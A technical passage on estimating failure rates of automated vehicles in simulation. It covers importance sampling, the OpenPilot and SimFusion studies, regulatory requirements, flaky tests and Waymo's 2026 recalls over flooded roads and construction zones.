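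*P* = ∫ *I*(*x*) *p*(*x*) d*x* = ∫ *I*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *q*(*x*) d*x*.

Testers draw *N* tests from *q*, give each failure the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), add up the weights and divide by *N*.

In the example of the car that never brakes, the tests cover pedestrian speeds from 2 to 10 m/s evenly, but real pedestrians walk at 2 to 3 m/s, an eighth of that range. A collision with a pedestrian slower than 3 m/s therefore has a weight of 8, and one with a faster pedestrian has a weight of 0. About 4.5 per cent of the tests end in a collision with a pedestrian slower than 3 m/s, and multiplying that by 8 gives the correct rate of 36 per cent.

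When failures are rare, this method can require far fewer tests. Suppose again that *P* is 0.0001, and that the testers place half of their tests in the failure region, with values there in the same proportions as in real traffic. Values in that region are then 0.5/0.0001 = 5,000 times as common in the tests as on the road, so each failure has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. Of 100 tests, about 50 fail, give or take 5. The estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 100 = 0.0001, with a relative error of 10 per cent. Sampling at the rates found in real traffic would take about a million tests to reach the same relative error.

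No real study can save that much, because the example assumes the testers already know the answer. They must know where the failure region is to place half the tests in it, and they must know its natural probability to calculate the weight. In practice, they have to use some runs to find the region, and the distribution they draw from fits it only roughly.

Testers also need to be able to calculate *q*(*x*), the density from which they draw tests. A Bayesian optimiser picks each test according to earlier results, so its list of tests has no simple density. But testers can use such a search to locate failures, then draw new tests from a known distribution around those failures.

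### A missed region makes the car look safer

Suppose dense fog contributes 0.00006 of the 0.0001 failure probability and low sun contributes the other 0.00004. A search finds only the foggy failures, and the testers draw all their tests around those. The estimate settles at 0.00006, which is 40 per cent too low. Further tests narrow the error bars around the wrong value, and the testers can't tell from the results that they have missed the low-sun failures.

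A common precaution is to draw some tests from the natural distribution as well. With 900 tests aimed at fog and 100 drawn from natural traffic, the plan can in principle reach every failure. The formula then gives the right answer on average, but not in a typical study. The 100 natural tests have only a 0.4 per cent chance of including a failure in low sun. In the other 99.6 per cent of studies, the estimate stays near 0.00006. When a study does include such a failure, the failure has a weight of 10, because the plan draws those values a tenth as often as real traffic does. This adds 10/1,000 = 0.01 to the estimate, making it about 100 times too high.

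An unbiased method can still give an estimate that is nearly always too low. Testers should look at the largest weights, because if one dominates, the estimate depends mostly on a single run. Weights of similar size don't prove that the search has found every failure.

### OpenPilot on a simulated highway

Norden and colleagues estimated a failure rate for a complete driver-assistance system, Comma AI's OpenPilot, using adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of common ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that one run in ten has a time to collision below 2 seconds, one in ten of those falls below 1 second, one in ten of those falls below a still lower threshold, and one in ten of those crashes. The failure probability is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, but the program only has to estimate fractions near one in ten.

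At each step, the program discards the safest runs and replaces them with copies of the more dangerous ones. It then makes small random changes to the copies, accepting or rejecting each change so that the runs still follow the natural distribution above the current level of danger. The relative variance of the estimate grows with the logarithm of 1/*P*, whereas with plain random sampling it grows with 1/*P*. Going from one failure in 100 runs to one in 10,000 therefore doubles the relative variance instead of multiplying it by 100. The method can still miss a region of failures, since copies of foggy scenes may never turn into scenes with low sun.

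OpenPilot drove on about 1 km of highway in CARLA with five other vehicles, for at most 10 seconds per run. The natural distribution covered the weather, the vehicles' starting positions and speeds, and the behaviour of the other drivers. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, so the failures include some extreme near misses.

About one run in 10,000 failed. At roughly 20 m/s, a 10-second run covers 200 m, so the car failed about once every 2,000 km (1,250 miles). The researchers used about 160,000 plain random runs as a reference. At that rate, these would contain only about 16 failures, so chance alone makes the reference failure rate uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction.

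Splitting reduced the variance by a factor of up to ten for these failures, but plain random sampling was more efficient for events more common than about one in 1,000 runs. The researchers then trained a neural network on the failures they had found, to generate similar ones with a known probability density. Importance sampling from this network gave a variance about 100 times smaller than plain sampling did, even when plain sampling was given as many extra runs as splitting had used.

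The probabilities also helped to rank the failures. The failures formed four groups, which combined rain or direct sunlight with a low or high difference in speed. Failures in rain had twice the median likelihood of those in sunlight under the traffic model. In one crash in sunlight, the camera system correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planner used the average of the possible positions, which had shifted forward, and accelerated into the car.

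The failure rate from this 2019 study was never a good guide to real roads. At one failure per 1,250 miles, OpenPilot would have failed 8,000 times in the 10 million miles it had already driven, yet Norden and colleagues mention a lack of publicly discussed incidents. Radar may explain some of the difference, since most cars with OpenPilot had it and CARLA could not simulate it at the time. Human drivers, who were supposed to supervise, may also have prevented incidents. Comma AI had claimed one disengagement per hour in 2018, so drivers were taking over far more often than once in 1,250 miles. The simulated rate may also have been too high.

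### Scaling up to busier traffic

Importance sampling gets harder as the number of parameters grows, because the weight of a test is a product with a factor for each parameter whose distribution the testers have changed. Suppose they slightly shift the distributions of 50 parameters that don't affect the outcome, and each contributes a factor of 0.8 or 1.2 at random. The variance of the product is then 1.04⁵⁰ − 1, or about 6, so 700 weighted tests are worth only about 100 unweighted ones.

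Jesenski's thesis, *Simulation-based Methods for the Validation of Highly Automated Driving* (2026), addresses this problem by using cross-entropy sampling but shifting the distribution only for groups of parameters that matter for the outcome. The other parameters keep their natural distribution, so they contribute a factor of exactly 1 to the importance weight. Jesenski shows that this makes importance sampling feasible for complex scenarios of the kind found on public roads. The method reduces the computation needed for an estimate, but the estimate still depends on the traffic model.

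### What zero failures shows

If all the tests pass, testers can still calculate an upper limit for the failure probability. As a region that fills a share *p* of the space takes about 3/*p* random tests to hit with 95 per cent probability, the same calculation in reverse gives approximately

*P* ≤ 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the car's failure rate is 0.1 per cent. If the car failed more often than that, it would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5 per cent of the time. A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the limit to about 0.16 per cent.

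The rule is valid only for independent draws from the natural distribution, so it can give a false result when applied to a guided search. In the motion planner study by Awasthi and colleagues, 7 of 20 searches using probability of improvement missed one type of failure within 150 runs. The rule would have set the upper limit on that type's frequency at 3/150, or 2 per cent, but each type occurred in about 4 per cent of the runs on the full grid.

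When tests draw parameters uniformly from the declared ranges, the 0.1 per cent is an upper bound only on the share of the parameter space that fails. Testers can convert it into a bound on the probability of failure on the road if they know how much more common any values are in real traffic than in the tests. For example, if real pedestrian speeds are spread evenly over only an eighth of the tested range and the other parameters are distributed as in the tests, no values are more than 8 times as common on the road, so the probability of failure there is at most 0.8 per cent.

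Near-duplicate runs don't count as independent tests. If 3,000 runs consist of 30 small variations on each of 100 scenes, and the variations hardly affect the result, the upper limit on the failure rate is closer to 3/100 than to 3/3,000. After a repair, engineers need to draw new tests to calculate a new limit, because they have changed the software until it passed the old ones.

### How common are the dangerous conditions?

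All these calculations use *p*(*x*), so an error in it causes an error in the result. If the traffic model makes the values in the failure region ten times too rare, the estimated failure rate is also ten times too low, however many tests the simulator runs. Norden and colleagues call building and validating such models an open research question. They took their model of the other drivers from earlier work, in which it was checked against recorded highway traffic.

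Testers can easily measure how often each value of a single parameter occurs, since a camera above a road can record thousands of speeds in a day. Combinations of values are harder to measure because there are so many. If testers divide six parameters into ten intervals each, there are a million combinations, and 100,000 recorded scenes would cover at most 10 per cent of them.

Treating the parameters as independent avoids the problem but can give badly wrong estimates. Suppose 1 per cent of driving is in dense fog and 10 per cent is faster than 110 km/h. If speed and fog were independent, 0.1 per cent of driving would be both foggy and that fast. But drivers slow down in fog. If only 1 per cent of driving in fog is that fast, the true share is 0.01 per cent, and the model overstates the resulting crashes tenfold. Where rain falls mostly on dark winter evenings, the same assumption would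 make rainy nights look too rare.

Jesenski models these dependencies. Earlier scene models focused on simple roads, such as straight highways, and Jesenski extends them to intersections. He starts with Bayesian networks, which describe how the probability of each value depends on a few others. These scale badly as the number of learned parameters grows, so he switches to sum-product networks, which build a joint distribution by adding and multiplying simpler ones. Finally, he adds parameters for how critical a scene is, so that importance sampling can draw mostly dangerous scenes from the model.

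The frequency of rare values is even harder to estimate, because the data contain few or none of them. A normal distribution and a Laplace distribution can have the same mean and standard deviation and look similar near the middle. But about one value in 32,000 lies more than four standard deviations above the mean under the normal distribution, compared with one in 570 under the Laplace. A thousand recordings aren't enough to distinguish the two reliably that far out, since even under the Laplace distribution there is a 17 per cent chance of seeing no such value. If the car fails throughout that range and nowhere else, the choice of distribution changes the estimated failure rate by a factor of 55.

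With importance sampling, testers don't have to repeat the simulations when they get better traffic data. If they have stored each test's parameter values, result and *q*(*x*), they can recalculate the weights with the new *p*(*x*) in seconds. They can also try several plausible distributions and report how much the estimate changes, which is more honest than reporting a single figure with narrow error bars.

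### What the rules require

Current rules on automated driving require manufacturers to justify their choice of scenarios and show that their simulator is credible, but they don't impose one fixed failure rate. The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without an equipment fault, such as a camera blinded by the sun. It leaves manufacturers to set and justify their own acceptance criteria.

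In a footnote, the original text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the approval of fully automated vehicles, suggests 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative criterion. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

Simulating enough ordinary traffic to demonstrate such a rate is hardly feasible. By the rule for zero failures, it would take 30 million hours without a death, or almost 11 billion independent 10-second runs. The testers would also need a model of injuries to estimate deaths from the simulated collisions.

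Most of the regulation's requirements instead set limits in the parameter space. For example, when another car cuts in while travelling 60 km/h slower, an automated vehicle with no standing or unbelted passengers must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above 1.64 seconds, which is a gap of about 27 m. This applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. For lane changes and for pedestrians on motorways, the regulation uses the scenarios and parameter limits of UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping.

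On urban and rural roads, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. The pedestrians in the study by Majumdar and colleagues all moved faster, at 2 m/s (7.2 km/h) or more. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle only has to slow by 20 km/h before impact. The car that braked from 15 to 9 m/s before hitting a pedestrian between parked cars would meet this requirement, because it slowed by 21.6 km/h.

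Manufacturers must generate further scenarios to cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations" and support their parameter assumptions with evidence such as traffic recordings or accident data. For critical scenarios, the parameter values shouldn't be limited to those in a database. Authorities also assess the credibility of any virtual toolchain. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which is in force.

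The newest UN rules consist of two parallel texts. One is a Global Technical Regulation on automated driving systems, which governments established on 24 June 2026, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It doesn't automatically become national law, but each signatory is expected to start incorporating some or all of it or explain in writing why it can't, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

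The other text, draft UN Regulation 185, provides for the approval of vehicles and was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, the draft will count as adopted and enter into force immediately, at the end of January 2027.

In a session documented in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that both texts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring after approval than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft Global Technical Regulation, notes that the draft sets no single performance figure.

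Simulation is one of three kinds of evidence, alongside track tests and driving on real roads. According to NHTSA, the draft Global Technical Regulation also covers the testing system and environment the manufacturer used to show that the vehicle operates safely.

The draft regulation requires coverage. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph under which the safety case must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" for reasonable coverage of the operational design domain. Another paragraph calls for appropriate techniques to explore the parameter space. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, claims that miles driven don't count as evidence. That goes too far, because in a passage it quotes, assessors judge the combined coverage of virtual, track and real-world tests.

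The quoted paragraphs leave the choice of metric and target to the manufacturer. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a proposal for official guidance in which the European Commission suggests judging coverage by the operating environment, driving skills, types of scenario and traffic rules, and by how these depend on each other. The Commission acknowledges that none of these is enough alone. A manufacturer could also propose dispersion as a metric for the continuous parameters. But a plan with low dispersion spreads tests evenly across rare and common conditions, so meeting a coverage target doesn't show how often the car would fail.

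## What do synthetic scenes get wrong or leave out?

The accuracy of coverage figures and estimated failure rates depends on how realistic the simulated runs are. A crash in the simulator that wouldn't happen on the road is a spurious failure, and engineers may spend weeks on a fault that doesn't exist. The search can also miss a real failure when the car passes in the simulator but would crash on the road, and nothing in the results shows this. Both errors can come from false sensor data, a simulated car that moves differently from a real one, unrealistic behaviour of other road users, or a condition that nobody included as a parameter.

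### Sensors, tyres and other drivers

Chakra (2022) warns in *Exiting the Simulation* that small perception errors can cause catastrophic failures in planning and control. One reason is stopping distance, which was 17.1 m from 15 m/s in the earlier example. If that car's camera recognises a rendered pedestrian at 25 m, the car stops with 8 m to spare. If it recognises a real pedestrian in front of a cluttered shop window only at 15 m, the car hits her at almost 6 m/s, a failure that would not appear in the simulation. Simulation can also produce failures that would not occur on the road, because a network trained on photographs may miss a rendered pedestrian that looks slightly wrong. Sometimes the simulation leaves out a whole sensor, such as the radar in the OpenPilot study.

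Errors in vehicle dynamics often come from deliberate simplification. Many fast simulators use a kinematic bicycle model, which merges the front wheels into one and the rear wheels into one and assumes that the tyres never slip. In a bend with a radius of 25 m, a car at 15 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of 15² ÷ 25 = 9 m/s². The simulated car follows the bend, but a real car whose tyres can supply only 5 m/s² on a wet road slides out of its lane. A model can also underestimate what the real car can do. If the simulated brakes manage 5 m/s² and the real ones 8 m/s², braking from 15 m/s takes 22.5 m instead of 14.1 m, so the car hits a pedestrian 18 m ahead only in the simulator.

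Simulated road users can react too little or too well. Replayed cars that can't react, like those in *AETHER*, run into the back of the ego vehicle. Simulated drivers who always react well avoid collisions that a distracted human would not. If the ego vehicle merges 15 m ahead of a car that is 5 m/s faster, a simulated driver who reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² uses up only 4.6 m of the gap. A distracted human who takes 2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 16.3 m and hits the ego vehicle. A search with only attentive drivers would never reveal that the software merges too tightly.

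### Two simulators, two results

Comparing two simulators is cheaper than comparing a simulator with a road, and it shows how much a test's result depends on the simulator. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) paired a simple simulator with a detailed one for each of two driving systems: Autoware Mini, a small version of the open-source Autoware software, and FrenetiX, a motion planner. Both systems also drive real research cars.

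| Scenario | System | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | Autoware Mini | exact object positions, bicycle model | CARLA, with lidar and rigid-body physics | less than 1 m from the pedestrian while moving |
| Car cuts in | Autoware Mini | same | same | time to collision below 0.5 s |
| Highway lane change | FrenetiX | CommonRoad, two-dimensional | BeamNG.tech, with bodies that deform | less than 0.5 m from a vehicle, or over 2 m from the goal |

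The simple simulator for Autoware Mini gives the software the true state of the traffic lights and the true position of every obstacle, so the lidar can't miss anything. It shortens the average test from 30 seconds to 16 in the pedestrian scenario and from 320 seconds to 80 in the lane-change scenario.

Sorokin and colleagues first ran 592 scenarios in both simulators. The two gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5 per cent of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3 per cent for FrenetiX. An evolutionary search chose some of the scenarios to balance passes and failures better, so these rates do not apply to scenarios in general. A set with more harmless scenes would probably show higher agreement.

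Nearly all of the matching results were passes. Only 1.7 per cent of the scenarios, about 10 out of 592, failed in both simulators. For Autoware Mini, this means that only about 7 per cent of the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator failed in both. For FrenetiX, the figure is about 4 per cent.

The simulators agreed about as often as they would have by chance. Each simulator's failure rate can be calculated from figures in a footnote to the paper. In the data with 78.5 per cent agreement, one simulator produced a failure in 18 per cent of scenarios and the other in 7 per cent. If their results were unrelated, both would produce a pass in 76 per cent of scenarios and both a failure in 1 per cent, so they would agree about 77.5 per cent of the time. In the data with 62.3 per cent agreement, unrelated results would have matched in 67 per cent of scenarios. A failure in one simulator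 was therefore almost no help in predicting a failure in the other.

The paper is less clear about which kind of disagreement was more common. In the main text, the simple simulator misses failures much more often than it reports spurious ones, but the footnote's figures imply the opposite. In those figures, the 62 per cent is for Autoware Mini and the 78 per cent is for FrenetiX. The comparison with chance holds whichever simulator reported more failures.

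Some disagreements do not concern safety. A FrenetiX run fails if the car ends up more than 2 m from its goal, so a slightly different simulated acceleration might change the result.

### Predicting where the simulators disagree

SimFusion is a search that chooses a simulator for each test. A classifier trained on the 592 pairs of results uses a scenario's parameters to estimate the probability that the two simulators will agree. If the probability is above 0.8, the test runs in the simple simulator, and otherwise in the detailed one. The classifier only has to predict whether more detail would change the result, which Sorokin and colleagues consider much easier than predicting how well the car will drive, as the surrogate models described earlier must do.

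In the pedestrian scenario, the classifier looks up the seven training examples with the most similar ego speed, pedestrian speed and trigger distance. If all seven count equally, the simulators must have agreed on at least six, because 6/7 is 0.86 and 5/7 is only 0.71. The other two scenarios use classifiers built from decision trees.

The researchers chose the threshold of 0.8 with the Youden index, which is

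share of agreements recognised + share of disagreements recognised − 1.

The index weights both shares equally, although an unrecognised disagreement can hide a real failure, while an unrecognised agreement only leads to an unnecessary detailed run. The researchers call hidden failures the more critical error, which would justify a higher threshold than the index gives.

The classifiers had F1 scores of 0.87, 0.86 and 0.75. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted agreements that are correct with the share of actual agreements that the classifier finds. Based on the agreement rates in the main text, a rule that always predicted agreement would score about 0.88 for Autoware Mini and 0.77 for FrenetiX. F1 doesn't count correctly predicted disagreements, which are the classifier's main purpose, so the search results are a better test.

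### What the searches found

Sorokin and colleagues compared SimFusion with three other methods. Two of them used only one simulator each. The third used a surrogate model and ran the detailed simulator only when the prediction was uncertain. All four methods used the same evolutionary search and had the same time: 3 hours for the pedestrian scenario, 2.5 hours for the cut-in and 6 hours for the lane change. These are the average numbers of failures per search over six searches, counting only failures that occurred in the detailed simulator:

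| Method | Pedestrian | Cut-in | Lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator only | 16.7 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Detailed simulator only | 76.2 | 128.7 | 16.2 |
| Surrogate model | 164.0 | 87.7 | 36.5 |
| SimFusion | 246.8 | 177.3 | 43.8 |

The first row shows the danger of relying on a fast simulator. In the cut-in scenario, it ran 3,675 tests over the six searches and found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. The detailed simulator, used alone, found 772 failures in about half as many tests.

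SimFusion found the most failures in all three scenarios, on average 2.1 times as many as the detailed simulator alone. It also found more kinds of failure. When the researchers grouped all the failures by features such as speed and smallest distance, SimFusion had found examples of 94, 100 and 88 per cent of the groups in the three scenarios, compared with 60, 83 and 77 per cent for the detailed simulator alone. In the pedestrian scenario, though, SimFusion's failures were spread much less evenly over the groups than the detailed simulator's, so many of them were probably near-duplicates.

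The classifier seems to account for less than half of the improvement. When the researchers replaced it with a random choice between the simulators, SimFusion outperformed this version by 17 per cent for Autoware Mini and 22 per cent for FrenetiX. Random choice would have found about 36 failures in the lane-change scenario, compared with 16 for the detailed simulator alone and 44 for SimFusion. By this estimate, about 70 per cent of the improvement came simply from mixing the simulators, and the proportion for Autoware Mini is similar. The paper nevertheless attributes the gains to the classifier.

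It isn't obvious why mixing the simulators helps so much. In the lane-change scenario, the simple simulator saved enough time for 118 tests per search instead of 70. But in the cut-in scenario, SimFusion ran slightly fewer tests than the detailed simulator alone (305 versus 320) and still found 38 per cent more failures. Perhaps the simple simulator's scores, which contain no sensor errors, gave the evolutionary search a clearer direction.

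SimFusion ran the detailed simulator 3,085 times during its searches, 31 per cent fewer than the 4,500 runs made by the search that used only that simulator. Its training data required another 592 detailed runs, which reduces the saving to 18 per cent. The count also seems to omit the runs that confirmed failures from the simple simulator, since the pedestrian scenario has 1,481 confirmed failures but only 1,447 detailed runs.

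Collecting the classifier's training data also takes time. In the pedestrian scenario it took 7.4 hours, more than twice as long as a search. Spread over six searches, this raises the average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds. With only one search, the average would be about 152 seconds, slightly more than the 142 seconds with the detailed simulator alone. The classifier therefore saves time only if it is reused, but a change to the driving software may change where the simulators disagree.

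### Failures that the simple simulator missed

Sorokin and colleagues checked what SimFusion had missed by rerunning, in the detailed simulator, a sample of the tests that had passed in the simple one. In the rerun, 20 per cent of the pedestrian tests and 16 per cent of the lane-change tests failed. The paper doesn't give the sample sizes, so the uncertainty of these figures is unknown.

If the samples are representative, SimFusion would have missed a substantial number of failures. It used the simple simulator for about 1,000 tests in the six pedestrian searches, so it would have missed up to about 34 failures per search while finding 247. In the lane-change scenario, it would have missed about 10 and found 44.

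A threshold of 0.8 makes losses of this size likely. If the classifier's probabilities were accurate, up to a fifth of the tests just above the threshold would give different results in the two simulators. In a small check during the searches, the classifier for the pedestrian scenario identified 72 per cent of the actual agreements, down from 97 per cent before. Evolutionary searches move towards dangerous scenes, so many of the scenes it classified may have been unlike its training data.

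*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes a stricter approach, which is to run each test in several detailed simulators and prefer the failures on which they agree. This removes failures caused only by one simulator's peculiarities, but multiplies the computing time. It can also remove real failures that only one of the simulators is good enough to reproduce. In the SimFusion data, a rule that accepted only failures found in both simulators would have kept about 10 of the 592 scenarios and discarded every failure that needs a realistic lidar to occur. If all the simulators omit the same thing, such as glare from a wet road, they can produce the same wrong result.

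### When the same test gives different results

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nobody has changed it. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of the driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky. The causes included bugs in the simulator and its use of a rendering engine.

Runs of the same scene can also differ when the driving software and the simulator are separate programs, because a message may arrive just before a time step in one run and just after it in the next. The driving software may also make random choices. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes an elevator controller that assigns elevators to passengers with an evolutionary algorithm and can send different elevators even when the simulated building is the same. The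 paper reports the same effect in a generative control model, which can choose different actions from the same instructions and starting state. Driving models that randomly sample their plans would behave in the same way.

Flakiness, or random variation between runs of the same test, can make a search look more successful than it is. Suppose that in each of 100 different tests, the car passes the pedestrian at 1.5 m on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m between runs. If each test is run once, the closest pass will typically be about 0.25 m because it is the smallest of 100 random values. An adaptive search would concentrate on that test, even though a repeat would typically give about 1.5 m. Testers should therefore rerun the tests with the best results before building on them.

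Hidden failures are harder to deal with. If a scene fails in one run out of ten, there is a 73 per cent chance that three runs will all pass. Testers need 29 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, and repeating every test that many times would use up most budgets. They can instead repeat only the tests that came close to failing.

Flakiness also complicates simplifying a failing test. In delta debugging, a program removes parts of the test and keeps each removal if the test still fails. Suppose the test fails in 70 per cent of runs when the real cause is present. With one run per removal, the program wrongly puts back an irrelevant part 30 per cent of the time. If it runs the test three times and accepts the removal when any run fails, this error drops to 3 per cent. But if the test still fails in 10 per cent of runs without the real cause, the program now has a 27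 per cent chance of accepting a removal that eliminated the cause.

Some of the disagreement between the simulators in the SimFusion study may also come from flakiness. If a scene fails in 30 per cent of runs in the detailed simulator, two of those runs will disagree 42 per cent of the time. Running all 592 scenarios twice in the detailed simulator would have shown how much disagreement to expect from flakiness alone. Sorokin and colleagues report only that preliminary experiments showed no substantial flakiness, and that they repeated detailed runs when the results were inconsistent.

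Their time step in CARLA may be a larger problem. It was 0.15 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 2.25 m. If the program measures the distance to the pedestrian only once per step, it can miss the moment when the car is less than 1 m away. The timing of the steps can then determine whether a test passes.

Making a simulator fully repeatable stops results from varying between runs, but it doesn't make them more realistic. CARLA's synchronous mode, for example, never shows what happens when the driving software responds late. On a real road, light, tyre grip and computing delays vary constantly, so a scene in which the vehicle fails in 30 per cent of simulated runs may well be dangerous. The useful figure for such a scene is its failure rate over many runs.

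### Taking a failure to a test track

Every failure in the SimFusion table occurred in a detailed simulator. The study includes no track tests, and it is not known how many of the failures would occur with a real car. Researchers could try the scenes on a test track, with a soft dummy in place of the pedestrian, since Autoware Mini drives a Lexus at the University of Tartu and FrenetiX drives a Volkswagen van in Munich.

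The real car has to drive itself during a replay, because steering it along its simulated path would show only that the path leads to a collision. The dummy repeats the pedestrian's motion as exactly as the equipment allows, but that may not be exact enough to reproduce the collision. In simulation, the car that never brakes hits a pedestrian who walks at 2.8 m/s and starts when the car is 36 m away. If the dummy starts when the car is 38 m away, it will have left the car's path before the car arrives. An engineer could then blame the simulator for a miss caused only by a 2 m error in the trigger distance.

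At the same walking speed, collisions occur for trigger distances from about 27 to 37.5 m. A replay at 32 m would still produce a collision if the trigger distance were off by about 5 m in either direction. Glancing failures are the hardest to reproduce on a track, so it makes sense to begin with a failure from the middle of its region and approach the boundary later.

Track tests are slow, so the samples are small. If 8 out of 10 simulated failures also occur on the track, the true share could be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). Testers also have to replay scenes that passed, to find failures the simulator missed. If 20 per cent of the passes were wrong, as in the pedestrian sample, replaying 14 randomly chosen passes would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong pass. If only 1 per cent were wrong, testers would need to replay 299, as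 with random tests in a simulator.

When a replay contradicts the simulation, the recordings can help locate the error. If the real lidar detected the dummy later than the simulated one did, the sensor model is wrong. If it detected the dummy at the same distance and the software gave the same braking command, but the car took longer to stop, the vehicle model is wrong. The behavior of other road users is the one part of the scene that a track test can't check, because the dummy and any other cars follow the testers' script there too.

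### Conditions nobody made a parameter

A condition without a parameter keeps the simulator's default value, which is usually harmless. For example, the road is dry, every lane is open and nobody is directing traffic. No search plan can find a failure that requires a different value, even if it covers the parameter space completely (a dispersion of zero).

Waymo's recalls in 2026 show which conditions caused trouble for a company with a large fleet. The earliest covered 3,791 vehicles and concerned flooded roads. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places with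 a higher risk of flooded fast roads.

The car had seen the water, so it would have passed a test of perception alone. A closed-loop test could also have missed the problem. If the simulator draws water as a shiny surface but leaves the tyres' grip unchanged, the car drives through unharmed and a collision oracle records a pass. To reveal the failure, the scene needs a water-depth parameter, physics that let the car lose control, or an oracle that requires the car to stop before water it can't cross. Road speed should also vary, since the filing places the defect on higher-speed roads.

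NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a recall of 3,871 vehicles over their behaviour around freeway construction zones. In six events in Phoenix in April, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane and into an active construction area. According to the filing, the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

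Roadworks belong to the third of the six PEGASUS layers, so testers who worked through those layers would have included them. But if the wrong priority was the cause, the car might pass a test with only a construction zone or only another hazard. The failure would require both, with a gap between the cones wide enough for the car. A covering array of pairs would include both hazards together only if testers had made each one a parameter.

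Waymo updated the software on all its driverless vehicles by 29 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed cars when the software detected that they might be in one. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that eight cars still entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo released another update to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three days later three more cars drove into lanes closed off by cones.

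California then banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, and the company stopped driving on freeways throughout the US, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these events. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, notes that staying off freeways is the remedy for now. As with the floods, Waymo has temporarily removed the condition from the operational design domain. The autumn events may have had different causes from the earlier ones, so they don't prove that the June repair failed.

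A second recall in November shows why it can be hard to think of the right parameter. A Waymo car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, then something temporarily blocked the view of the officer, and there was a collision. A simulator with parameters for the officer's position and hand signals could still miss this. Suppose the software retains a stop signal for 2 seconds after it last detects the officer. The car waits correctly if a passing truck hides the officer for 1 second, but drives off too early if the truck hides the officer for 3 seconds. A search would have to vary the length of the obstruction to find the difference.

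The filings on floods and construction zones don't mention simulation, and the field for the cause of the defect is blank in both. Waymo may never have simulated these conditions, or it may have simulated them only at lower speeds or without other hazards. The cars may also have passed simulated tests because the synthetic water or cones were too easy to recognise, or the tests may have revealed the problem and Waymo judged the risk acceptable. The filings are consistent with all of these explanations, so they can't show whether a better parameter search would have prevented the events.

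Leaving something out of a simulation can also produce spurious failures. Waymo's June remedy included operational changes to keep cars away from planned construction zones and more help from remote staff for cars that enter one anyway. A simulation of only the car and its software would send the car into zones the real service would avoid.

Testers can't list the conditions they have failed to think of, but they can estimate how often new ones will turn up. The Good–Turing formula, which grew out of wartime codebreaking, uses the types of event that have occurred exactly once:

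chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ types seen once ÷ all events.

If a company has sorted 400 road incidents into types and 12 of those types have only one example, about 3 per cent of future incidents should be of a type it has never seen. This estimate depends on the cars continuing to drive in similar conditions, so it is of little use for a service that has just moved onto freeways or into a city with heavier rain.

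## How much control is lost when scenes become more realistic?

A simulator that learns from recordings of real streets can reproduce conditions that have no parameter, such as glare from a wet road. But without a parameter, testers can't switch the glare off to see whether it caused a crash. How much control they lose depends on how the simulator makes its scenes.

### Measuring control and realism

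Requesting one small change to a scene is enough to compare simulators. Suppose a pedestrian who walks at 2.8 m/s starts to cross when the car is 38 m away, and the tester wants her to start when it is 36 m away, with nothing else changed. For the car in the earlier example, which holds 15 m/s and never brakes, this change turns a miss by 0.03 seconds into a collision.

A scene is controllable if the run has the requested parameter value, that value can be changed without changing anything else, and the same request always gives the same run. Testers can check the value by comparing the requested trigger distance with the actual distance in the run. They can check repeatability by running the same request several times and measuring how much the results vary.

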